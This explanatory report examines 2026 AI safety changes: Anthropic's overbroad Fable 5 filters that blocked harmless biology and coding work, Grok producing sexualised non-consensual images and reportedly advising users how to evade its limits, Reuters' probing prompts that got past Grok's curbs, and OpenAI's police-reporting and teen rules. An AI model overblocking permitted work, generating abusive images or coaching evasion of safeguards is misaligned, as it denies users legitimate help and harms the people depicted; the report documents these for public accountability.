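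Mercor, which runs the APEX family of benchmarks, retested Fable 5 after its return. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives the share of tasks the model solved on its first attempt.

| Mercor test | June version | July version |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering, overall | About 65% | 54.8% |
| Software engineering: integration tasks | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Software engineering: diagnosing faults from a running system's data | 69.7% | 50.3% |
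| Professional-services tasks done by an agent | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Nearly all of the loss in software engineering came from diagnosing faults, which is close to what Anthropic had warned about. A general decline in the model is unlikely, because a weaker model should also have scored lower on professional services, and that score barely moved. Mercor blames the new classifier, which fits the pattern, but it didn't publish how many tasks the filter had diverted. Even after the drop, Fable 5 stayed 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8 and kept first place.

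Many users nevertheless believed that Anthropic had made the model itself worse. The blogger paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that a July rerun of BridgeBench, another outside benchmark, showed that the classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. For someone stuck on a difficult bug, the effect was much the same as if Fable 5 had become worse, because they got an answer from an older model instead of the one they had chosen.

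Mercor's results probably come closest to isolating how much the order hurt users, since the model stayed the same and the new classifier was the main announced change. The harm was large for one kind of work and close to nothing elsewhere. The fallback limited the harm for users who had it on, because Opus 4.8 still made a serious attempt at diverted tasks.

### Biology opens up in August

The first big loosening came on 6 August, five weeks after Fable 5's return, and applied to the biology filter, which the government had never complained about. Anthropic reported about 85 per cent fewer biology fallbacks across its products.

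Staff rewrote the rules for Fable 5's classifier to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, created new training data and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it would still generally block harmful and dual-use research. Fable 5 could now explain a lab result or a set of symptoms, help a student with biology and support doctors on clinical tasks.

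If Anthropic's figure is right, the launch filter was so broad that roughly 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks involved requests that the new rules allow. The change did little for professional biologists, though. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional research or drug development.

Anthropic has kept that part of the block because dangerous and useful research can look identical. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. The company says capable attackers know this and disguise their requests as ordinary research. A more accurate classifier can't fully solve that problem because an attacker and a legitimate researcher may send exactly the same text, so Anthropic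 would need to know who was asking.

### Finding software flaws becomes allowed again

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with a new cybersecurity filter. According to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the filter blocks 60 per cent fewer false positives, and users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, could expect around 60 per cent fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5's previous filter.

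Part of the improvement came from a change in the rules. Within about eleven weeks of the order, Fable 5.1 was allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which had been blocked and was most of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June. Writing exploits is still banned, so the one piece of exploit code in the Amazon report would still break the rules. Penetration testing is also still banned, as is searching for flaws in compiled programs, where the source code isn't available.

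In the system card, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. It also says the filter produces fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though it is still more likely to fire than Opus 5's. The margin can widen while false positives fall if the classifier has become more precise and the rules now permit more. In the invented example, suppose a retrained classifier still catches 990 harmful requests but stops 60 per cent fewer harmless ones, 19,980 instead of 49,950. Compared with the loosest setting, it would then block 111 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one, down from 444.

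By Anthropic's count, programmers using Fable 5.1 in September ran into fewer mistaken blocks than they had with the launch version in June, before the government intervened. The July classifier's increase in mistaken blocks therefore seems to have lasted about two months.

Some outside evidence points the same way. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on programming tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails. Fable 5.1 solved 58 of 63 runs, tying Opus 5 for first place. They remarked that "it does security work now", but they didn't measure how often the filter fired.

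Anthropic also gave a rough measure of how much the remaining filter reduced performance. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult computing tasks, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9. In a footnote that paddo quotes, Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise" cyber safeguards had intervened. According to paddo, none of the tasks concerns cybersecurity, so the whole gap would come from false positives. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could account for some of the gap, and the footnote's wording suggests that the filter users received reduces performance less.

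Anthropic eased the data rules at the same time. Eligible businesses could use Fable 5.1 without the 30-day storage while Anthropic built a system that keeps the records on the customer's infrastructure and still scans them for misuse.

Commercial pressure explains these changes better than government action does. Anthropic had promised at launch to reduce false positives, and customers were impatient. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

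### Fable 5.2 loosens the filter again

Blocks fell again with Fable 5.2 on 9 November. In early testing across three of its products, Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 per cent and biology blocks by about 40 per cent.

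The total cut in cybersecurity blocks is clearly large, but its exact size is uncertain. Multiplying the September and November cuts gives a rough estimate of 84 per cent, which would leave about 16 blocks for every 100 on Fable 5. The estimate is rough because the two figures measure slightly different things. The September one counts interventions per Claude Code session, while the November one counts blocks across the chat app, Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks.

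Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. This is harder to check than the fall in blocks, because users notice when the filter stops them, while nobody reliably notices the harmful requests it misses. For Fable 5.1, the company had at least commissioned attacks from two outside organisations, along with automated testing by the security firm Gray Swan, and found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. Part of the safety work on Fable 5.2 has also moved from judging single requests to looking for patterns of misuse across many, which may let Anthropic allow a borderline question that it would once have blocked immediately.

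The remaining restrictions still mostly affect security professionals and life scientists. Fable 5.2 redirects penetration testing and exploit writing to Opus 4.8 and most biology research to Opus 5, and anyone who needs more has to apply for Mythos 5.2. In September, Mythos 5.1 was open only to some US organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two verification programmes as recently expanded. Large business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's code-scanning product without joining the cybersecurity programme.

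## What did regulators get xAI to change in Grok, and did the changes work?

Grok had already caused public harm when regulators stepped in, whereas the dispute over Fable 5 was about what a hacker might do with the model. In late December 2025, users of X, the social network owned by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and xAI made concessions in stages. The surge of images on X subsided within about two weeks, but at the end of January reporters could still get similar images from Grok in private.

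### How users made the images

Anyone on X could reply to another person's photo, mention Grok's account and type a request such as "put her in a bikini". The account then posted an altered picture in the replies. Plain requests worked without a jailbreak. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95 per cent were replies, and nearly all of those came from someone other than the original poster.

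Demand for Grok's images jumped on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

How many of these were sexualised depends on the definition. The Times used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether each picture was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41 per cent of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk has sued, took a random sample of 20,000, included men and children, and counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear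 as sexual. By that standard, 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That implies about 3 million in total.

The lower figure is safer, and a separate count supports it. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January. At that rate, Grok would have produced about 1.4 million in nine days.

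The figures for children are less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated more than 23,000 overall. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from an AI-generated picture adds more doubt. Bouchaud found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing in a sample of the same size from a slightly earlier period. Even the lowest of these estimates means thousands of images. X was also slow to remove them. On 15 January, 29 per cent of the images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

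### Two weeks of official demands and company concessions

| Date in January 2026 | What officials did | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | French authorities opened an investigation | Musk warned that people making illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people uploading it |
| 5 | Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain itself | |
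| 8–9 | The European Commission ordered X to keep its Grok records until the end of 2026 | X answered Ofcom and limited Grok's image tools on X to paying users |
| 12 | Ofcom opened a formal investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok by this date | |
| 14–16 | California's attorney general opened an investigation, then ordered X and xAI to stop the images | X announced a block on editing photos of real people into revealing clothing, with further limits in some countries |
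| 26 | The Commission opened a formal investigation | |

The first apparent promise of a fix came from Grok's own account, which posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). This was weak evidence that xAI had done anything, because the account generates replies to anyone who addresses it. When X users asked about Ofcom's inquiry, it also produced a message supporting compliance with British law (quoted in Lyons, 2026, *UK communication regulator Ofcom takes aim at Grok*).

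Meanwhile, Musk posted at least 30 times on 7 and 8 January celebrating Grok's users and features, according to the online publication Indicator.

The limit to paying users sharply reduced the number of images, but it didn't ban any kind of image. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that verified users had made 22 per cent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. It concluded that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". Payment does make abusers easier to trace, which may deter some. But non-payers could get round the limit by using similar tools on Grok's own website, according to Creatives Unite's *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore*.

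The 14 January measures were broader and applied to paying users too. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes two rules. X blocked altered photos of "real people in revealing clothing" worldwide, but blocked newly generated pictures of the same kind only where they were illegal. X did not name those places, so users couldn't tell from the announcement whether the second rule applied to them.

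The changes largely worked on Grok's public account. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to under 10 per cent by 13–14 January. Much of that fall came before or as X made its announcement, so X had probably already begun adjusting Grok, although the paywall may also have changed what people asked for. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

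Officials mostly welcomed the announcement before anyone had tested the changes at length. Ofcom called it "a welcome development", and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. The European Commission said it would assess the changes carefully.

### The Reuters retest

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*, published on 3 February, was the most direct test of the new rules. Nine reporters, six men and three women in the US and Britain, gave Grok photos of themselves and one another fully clothed on 14–16 January and again on 27–28 January. They pretended the pictures showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions.

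In the first round of tests, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporter had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said the purpose was to degrade them. One London reporter told Grok that a shy colleague was a survivor of childhood abuse and definitely didn't consent. Grok still made pictures of him in a small bikini, covered in oil.

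In the second round Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts, or 67 per cent, down from 82 per cent in the first. Reuters could not determine whether xAI had changed anything. If the prompts were equally demanding and Grok had stayed the same, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The second round is still more damaging for xAI. The first began on the day of the announcement, so an unfinished rollout might explain its results, but that explanation was much weaker two weeks later.

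Even when Grok produced no such image, it seldom refused outright. It called the request inappropriate for only seven of the 24 prompts that failed across both rounds. For the other 17, it gave no reply, showed a generic error or returned pictures of different people who seemed to be invented.

The reporters put identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. Other companies could therefore already prevent what xAI was failing to prevent. But the reporters wrote the prompts to probe for weaknesses, so the results don't show how often ordinary users got such images. The reporters also didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, the material most likely to fall under US laws against AI-generated abuse.

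xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. Its repeated reply was "Legacy Media Lies."

### Why the public account improved first

Reuters considered its results consistent with the quieter public account, because X had mainly restricted what Grok posted publicly. Conger and colleagues found that the new limits did not apply to the standalone app or website, where users receive pictures in private and can then post them anywhere. AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok, and most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, including fake images of politicians and some people who might have been minors. Euronews (2026) reported the finding a week after X's announcement. AI Forensics didn't explain how it chose the conversations, so the finding doesn't show what share of all private use was sexual.

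The law gave xAI a reason to treat Grok on X differently from standalone Grok. Britain's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act were written mainly for platforms where users share content. Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in standalone Grok because of gaps in how the British law covers chatbots. AI Forensics said the EU act did not cover Grok's website and apps, and warned that the harmful tools would remain available there even if enforcement against X became stronger.

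xAI also had ordinary reasons to deal with the public account first. Public pictures humiliated their victims in front of an audience and did more damage to X's reputation. But the order of the fixes matches what regulators could punish, and X's statement that it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity gave little hint that the private tools were still open.

### What Ofcom obtained by October

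Ofcom obtained some changes to Grok through discussions outside its formal case. In an October update, Ofcom (2026) reported that xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, had stopped people with UK internet addresses from using standalone Grok's image tools to view, make or share pornography. The company had also stopped its companion chatbots, including one called Ani, from holding sexually explicit conversations with UK users.

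Because these rules apply only in Britain, they are the best evidence of what one regulator achieved. France, California and several Asian governments were also pressing xAI in January, so the worldwide block can't be credited to Ofcom alone. But xAI had little reason other than Ofcom's pressure to single out British users in later months. That pressure was informal, as Ofcom was still discussing with xAI how far the law applied to standalone Grok.

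Ofcom says that in January, after it intervened, the company blocked people from using standalone Grok to make or view images of real people in revealing clothes such as bikinis. But in its test, Reuters was getting such images until 28 January, and at least one of the successful reporters was in London. The block may have come after that reporter's attempt, or it may have been easy to get past. The published results don't separate British from American attempts, so they don't show which explanation is right.

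In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform. This shows a failure to remove pictures, but not necessarily that Grok was still making them.

Ofcom's formal case against X was unfinished in October. It had examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how X decided what to remove. It had also found that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X, which X fixed. Before making a final decision that X broke the law, Ofcom must issue a provisional one and let X respond. According to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026), X could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases a court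 could order internet providers to block X in Britain.

### The company's defence and the free-speech objection

Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reported that the Democratic attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies in November. Spicy mode is an adult setting that xAI added to its image generator in August 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*, Virginia alleges that X misled consumers about the January limits, since people could still make non-consensual images in the app and on the website. Virginia's investigators also reported that Grok sometimes told users how to evade its restrictions.

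The company says it promptly tightened its protections after learning of the misuse. HeadTopics' *SpaceXをオレゴン州とバージニア州が提訴 Grokの性的画像生成で*, a Japanese report on the lawsuits, adds that the company now screens every prompt before making an image and runs classifiers on every result. The company blames users who knowingly broke its terms and worked around its safeguards. That defence fits poorly with late December, when a one-line request was enough, but it could be true of later cases. Repeating the Reuters prompts would be a simple test of the new system.

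Musk objected to Ofcom's investigation on free speech grounds, writing that the UK wanted "any excuse" for censorship, as Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reported. Ofcom answers that it doesn't tell platforms which posts to remove, and only judges whether they take appropriate steps against content that is already illegal. That answer is convincing for sexual images of children and intimate images shared without consent, both of which X says it bans.

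The objection is stronger where restrictions also affect legitimate uses. As X worded it, the January block covers revealing pictures of real people whether or not they consented, so it could stop an adult from editing her own photo or a satirist from mocking a politician. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok for everyone there, including people who used it for homework. A British court order against X would affect millions of people who had never made such an image.

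Geoblocking partly addresses this concern, because it keeps one country's law from deciding what people elsewhere may create. But it protects the people in the pictures less than a worldwide block would. A block on UK internet addresses does nothing for a woman in Leeds if someone in another country alters her photo, and a British user can get around it with a service that routes traffic through another country.

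### The European Commission's unfinished case

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform. The investigation also covers whether X sent the Commission a risk report before deploying Grok's features, as the law requires for changes with a critical effect on a platform's risks. The case therefore doesn't depend only on how many illegal images appeared.

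X's risk reports may help the Commission. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual reports, and that in one of them it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

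On 3 December the case was still open, and Vergnolle described intense US pressure on Europe to enforce the act less strictly. The US government had already said it would join Musk's challenge to a separate €120 million fine on X over transparency, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

Since 2 December a newer EU law, the AI Act, has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and companies must build in adequate safeguards to offer image tools in the EU. The ban doesn't rely on the distinction between a platform and a chatbot, so it can apply to Grok's private app as well as its public account. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

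The EU ban may not apply to everything Grok did in January, though. The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images* says the ban covers "intimate" parts and sexually explicit activities, which might leave out many of the bikini pictures. The Commission is taking comments until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines for applying the ban.

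## How did deaths, and the official response to them, change chatbot rules?

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account. Staff reviewed the chats, which reportedly mentioned gun violence, and the company banned the account without telling police. Canadian ministers faulted OpenAI mainly for not reporting what it knew, whereas regulators had faulted xAI for what Grok produced.

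According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province alleges that the OpenAI employees who reviewed the chats saw a credible risk and recommended going to the authorities. The province says company leaders declined because the case fell short of a "higher threshold" for credible and imminent threats. No court has ruled on this claim. OpenAI gave the chats to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force, after the shooting, but has refused to show them to provincial officials.

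### The letter of 26 February

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned senior OpenAI staff to Ottawa on 24 February. He said afterwards that ministers were disappointed because the company had offered no "concrete changes", and Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened new legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Two days later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Solomon with a list of "immediate steps", some of which the company had already taken.

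The biggest change on the list predated the shooting. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had worked with mental-health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts "several months ago" to revise its criteria for reporting users to police. Staff could now report someone who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, if they still saw a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote only 16 days after the shooting, so the ministers can't have prompted this tightening. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* reported that OpenAI had also said in late August 2025 that chats suggesting a danger to others could go to human reviewers and then to the police.

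O'Leary also wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it found the account today. This is hard to test, since she already knew how the case had ended. If she was right, then for some months before the attack OpenAI had criteria under which it would have reported the attacker's account, but it apparently didn't apply them to accounts it had already banned.

Other items were new promises:

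- OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police. O'Leary credited this one to a request from the ministers.
- It would get better at catching banned users who come back. OpenAI already had a system for this, but it missed a second account belonging to the attacker, which the company found only after the attacker's name became public. Here the company's own discovery came first.
- It would periodically review the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence. O'Leary didn't say whose idea this was.

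She also promised to direct more users in distress to local helplines and to keep working with the Canadian government on the reporting criteria. None of the promises included a deadline or a number, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the company had kept them.

### From promises to lawsuits and a bill

Sam Altman spoke to Solomon by video the following Wednesday. Most of what the minister then announced repeated the letter, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. The main addition was that, according to Solomon, Altman had agreed to apply the new criteria to previously flagged users and report any who met them to the RCMP. That would close the gap the letter had exposed, but an OpenAI spokesperson asked about the call didn't confirm the agreement. Solomon also said OpenAI would report on its systems for finding repeat offenders, and that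 he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, to examine the report. In late April he said the institute was still assessing the company's protocols.

David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called Altman's public apology that month "grossly insufficient". Days later, OpenAI described its threshold for going to the police, which was still an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". So OpenAI had relaxed what evidence its staff need, but not how serious the threat has to be.

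Several victims' families announced lawsuits in California on 29 April, partly because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026). Witnesses filed 30 more in September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) quotes the premier blaming the company for walking away from mediation. The province sued OpenAI and Altman on 21 September, seeking money for a new school and a court order to prevent a repeat, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

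OpenAI said in October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It published no figure for any earlier quarter, so it's impossible to tell from this number whether the looser criteria led to more reports. It also didn't say how many referrals concerned Canadians or led police to a real threat. The company has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, with updates every six months.

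On 10 June, the government introduced the legislation that Fraser had threatened as part of a broader online harms bill, Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. According to Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026), chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk of harmful answers and behaviour, and be transparent about their thresholds for reporting users in a crisis. As described there, the bill would require companies to disclose when they call the police, but wouldn't specify when they must call. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the rules. Setting it up would take about 18 months after the bill passes, according to Global News' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*.

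The bill isn't law yet. A House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses in November, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026), and the Senate has yet to consider it. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before the committee, as MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December. For now, OpenAI's reporting of Canadian users is entirely voluntary.

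### The privacy objection

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, made the most detailed case against forcing companies to report more. Canada's earlier Online Harms Act, which died in Parliament in 2025, exempted private messages and didn't require companies to search for harmful content, except material that sexually victimises children. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, Geist (2026) argued that a chat with an assistant is much closer to a private message than to a public post. A company can't spot a dangerous user without analysing private conversations, so a duty to report would introduce the monitoring that the act's drafters deliberately left out. He told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them.

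Amber Mac, a Canadian technology commentator, replied that chatbots aren't like email because they are "designed to be agreeable and persuasive". Unlike an email service, a chatbot answers messages and may encourage the person who wrote them. That is a good reason to make the chatbot respond differently, but a weaker reason to call the police.

OpenAI's existing practice also complicates Geist's argument, because a duty to report wouldn't introduce monitoring to ChatGPT. The company already scans chats automatically and has trained staff review the ones it flags. The province's lawyers add that OpenAI already held the attacker's name, email address and approximate location, and that its privacy policy allowed it to share such data with authorities to protect the public. But a legal duty would require all companies to do what OpenAI chose to do, including any that now monitor less. It would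 also make the state the intended recipient of what they find.

Over-reporting is a serious worry because chatbots have so many users. OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users, so 200 referrals in a quarter is about one for every 5 million of them. If a company of that size feared penalties and reported one user in 100,000 instead, police would get 10,000 reports, nearly all of them probably about people who were venting, writing fiction or asking about the news. OpenAI had used a similar argument to defend its decision in 2025, saying that "over-enforcement" could harm young people, for example if police turned up unannounced.

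In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a McGill University memo to Solomon and Miller, Owen and Hayes (2026) called that worry "not entirely unreasonable" but said a company shouldn't settle the question alone. They opposed a law centred on reporting, partly because a report comes only when harm is already imminent. They wanted a regulator that could see each company's thresholds and require companies to assess risks in advance. Bill C-34 is close to what they asked for, but it leaves open how many innocent people a company may report, which is the question Geist cares about most.

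### Rules for teenagers

Changes for younger users began earlier and mostly followed lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. The orders didn't accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

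| Change | Date | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| Meta stops its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers | August 2025 | A press report, then a senator's inquiry and a letter from state attorneys general |
| OpenAI adds parental controls | September 2025 | The Raine lawsuit |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | November 2025 | A mother's lawsuit, then questions from regulators |
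| OpenAI adds under-18 rules to its Model Spec | December 2025 | Lawsuits, then new California laws and a letter from 42 attorneys general |
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | Lawsuits; a stricter California law followed in September |
| OpenAI limits weapons information for teenagers | October 2026 | Lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge |

The timing of OpenAI's changes was sometimes striking, though it doesn't prove that outside pressure caused them. Altman announced plans for stricter under-18 rules and an age-estimation system on 16 September 2025, the day of a Senate hearing at which Raine's father was due to testify. KnowTechie called the timing "no accident". OpenAI introduced parental controls two weeks later. According to the Turkish report *ChatGPT, ebeveyn denetimlerini devreye aldı*, from TRT Haber, OpenAI itself said it had done so after pressure over child safety. Yet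 OpenAI's *Introducing the Teen Safety Blueprint* says, "We aren’t waiting for regulation to catch up". Both statements can be true, since no law yet required the controls and a family was already suing.

Besides sending the alerts about self-harm, the controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and turn off features such as voice, memory and image generation. A teenager can unlink the account, but the parent is told, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*.

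Under the December rules, the model must avoid romantic, sexual or violent role-play with users aged 13 to 17, even when it isn't graphic, and must not help them hide risky behaviour from their caregivers. These limits apply even if the user calls a request fictional or educational, according to Fox News' *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain*. Critics quoted in the article pointed out that the models kept flattering people even though earlier versions of the Model Spec had banned excessive agreeableness.

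At Meta, press reporting prompted changes before any court or regulator did. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the company's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages, then changed its chatbots to avoid such conversations with teenagers and to stop discussing suicide and eating disorders with them. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built parental controls.

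Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented personalities, made the most drastic change. KPUG recounts that Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, alleging that a chatbot drew him into an abusive relationship. A year later, the company announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended conversation, its main product. This ban is easier to check than a rule about tone. The company cited questions from regulators among its reasons.

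### Did ChatGPT's teenage protections work?

The most detailed test of these protections in 2026 happened to span the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings, prompts and classifiers that OpenAI switches on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. OpenAI released it on 18 August. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes more than 4,000 test prompts, about half sent before the launch and half after. Before the testing, three child psychiatrists identified 201 of 390 mental-health prompts as calling for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. Testers then entered the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

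| What the answers to the 201 prompts included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any of these, or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

The drop from 77 to 74 per cent is about six answers and could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is about 20 answers, which is less likely to be chance. The share of answers naming a hotline fell from 63 to 3 per cent on depression prompts and from 88 to 77 per cent on suicide and self-harm prompts, but rose from 4 to 58 per cent on drug and alcohol prompts. Answers were about half as long after the launch, which may explain part of the decline, since shorter answers have less room for a phone number.

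Other results were better. The clinical reviewers judged much of the advice sound, and ChatGPT refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual role-play in both periods. But when asked to act out a violent scene with a woman threatening to shoot herself, it declined in one sentence and began the scene in the next.

The parental alerts did worst. Testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert. Longer tests, which ran for weeks, produced only four alerts. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch came within an hour.

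OpenAI objected that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, so most of the testing may have ended too early. Common Sense Media stood by its conclusion and replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer. It didn't say how many, which matters because the test used so few. OpenAI added the three-hour condition to its help page only after seeing a draft of the findings. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* also reports that OpenAI employees review every flagged chat before a parent hears of it, which spares families false alarms but takes time.

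Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the model between July and September, so the new settings may not have caused the differences. It also didn't measure how consistently its testers scored the answers. The institute that did the work takes money from the AI industry, including the OpenAI Foundation, which makes a bias against OpenAI less likely. But Common Sense Media also campaigns for laws on the subject, and it sponsored Adam's Law, which is named after Adam Raine. California's governor signed the law in September, and it takes effect in July 2027. The Los Angeles Times reported in *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) that ChatGPT failed tests tied to three of the law's requirements, although OpenAI had endorsed the law.

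### The limits on weapons questions

OpenAI announced its limits on weapons information on 30 October, three weeks after that report came out. When an adult's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT becomes more cautious with information that someone could misuse. For users whom OpenAI believes to be under 18, it plans to apply that caution even without warning signs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). A 16-year-old preparing for a hunting-safety course could therefore get the same cautious answers as an adult whose chats had shown warning signs.

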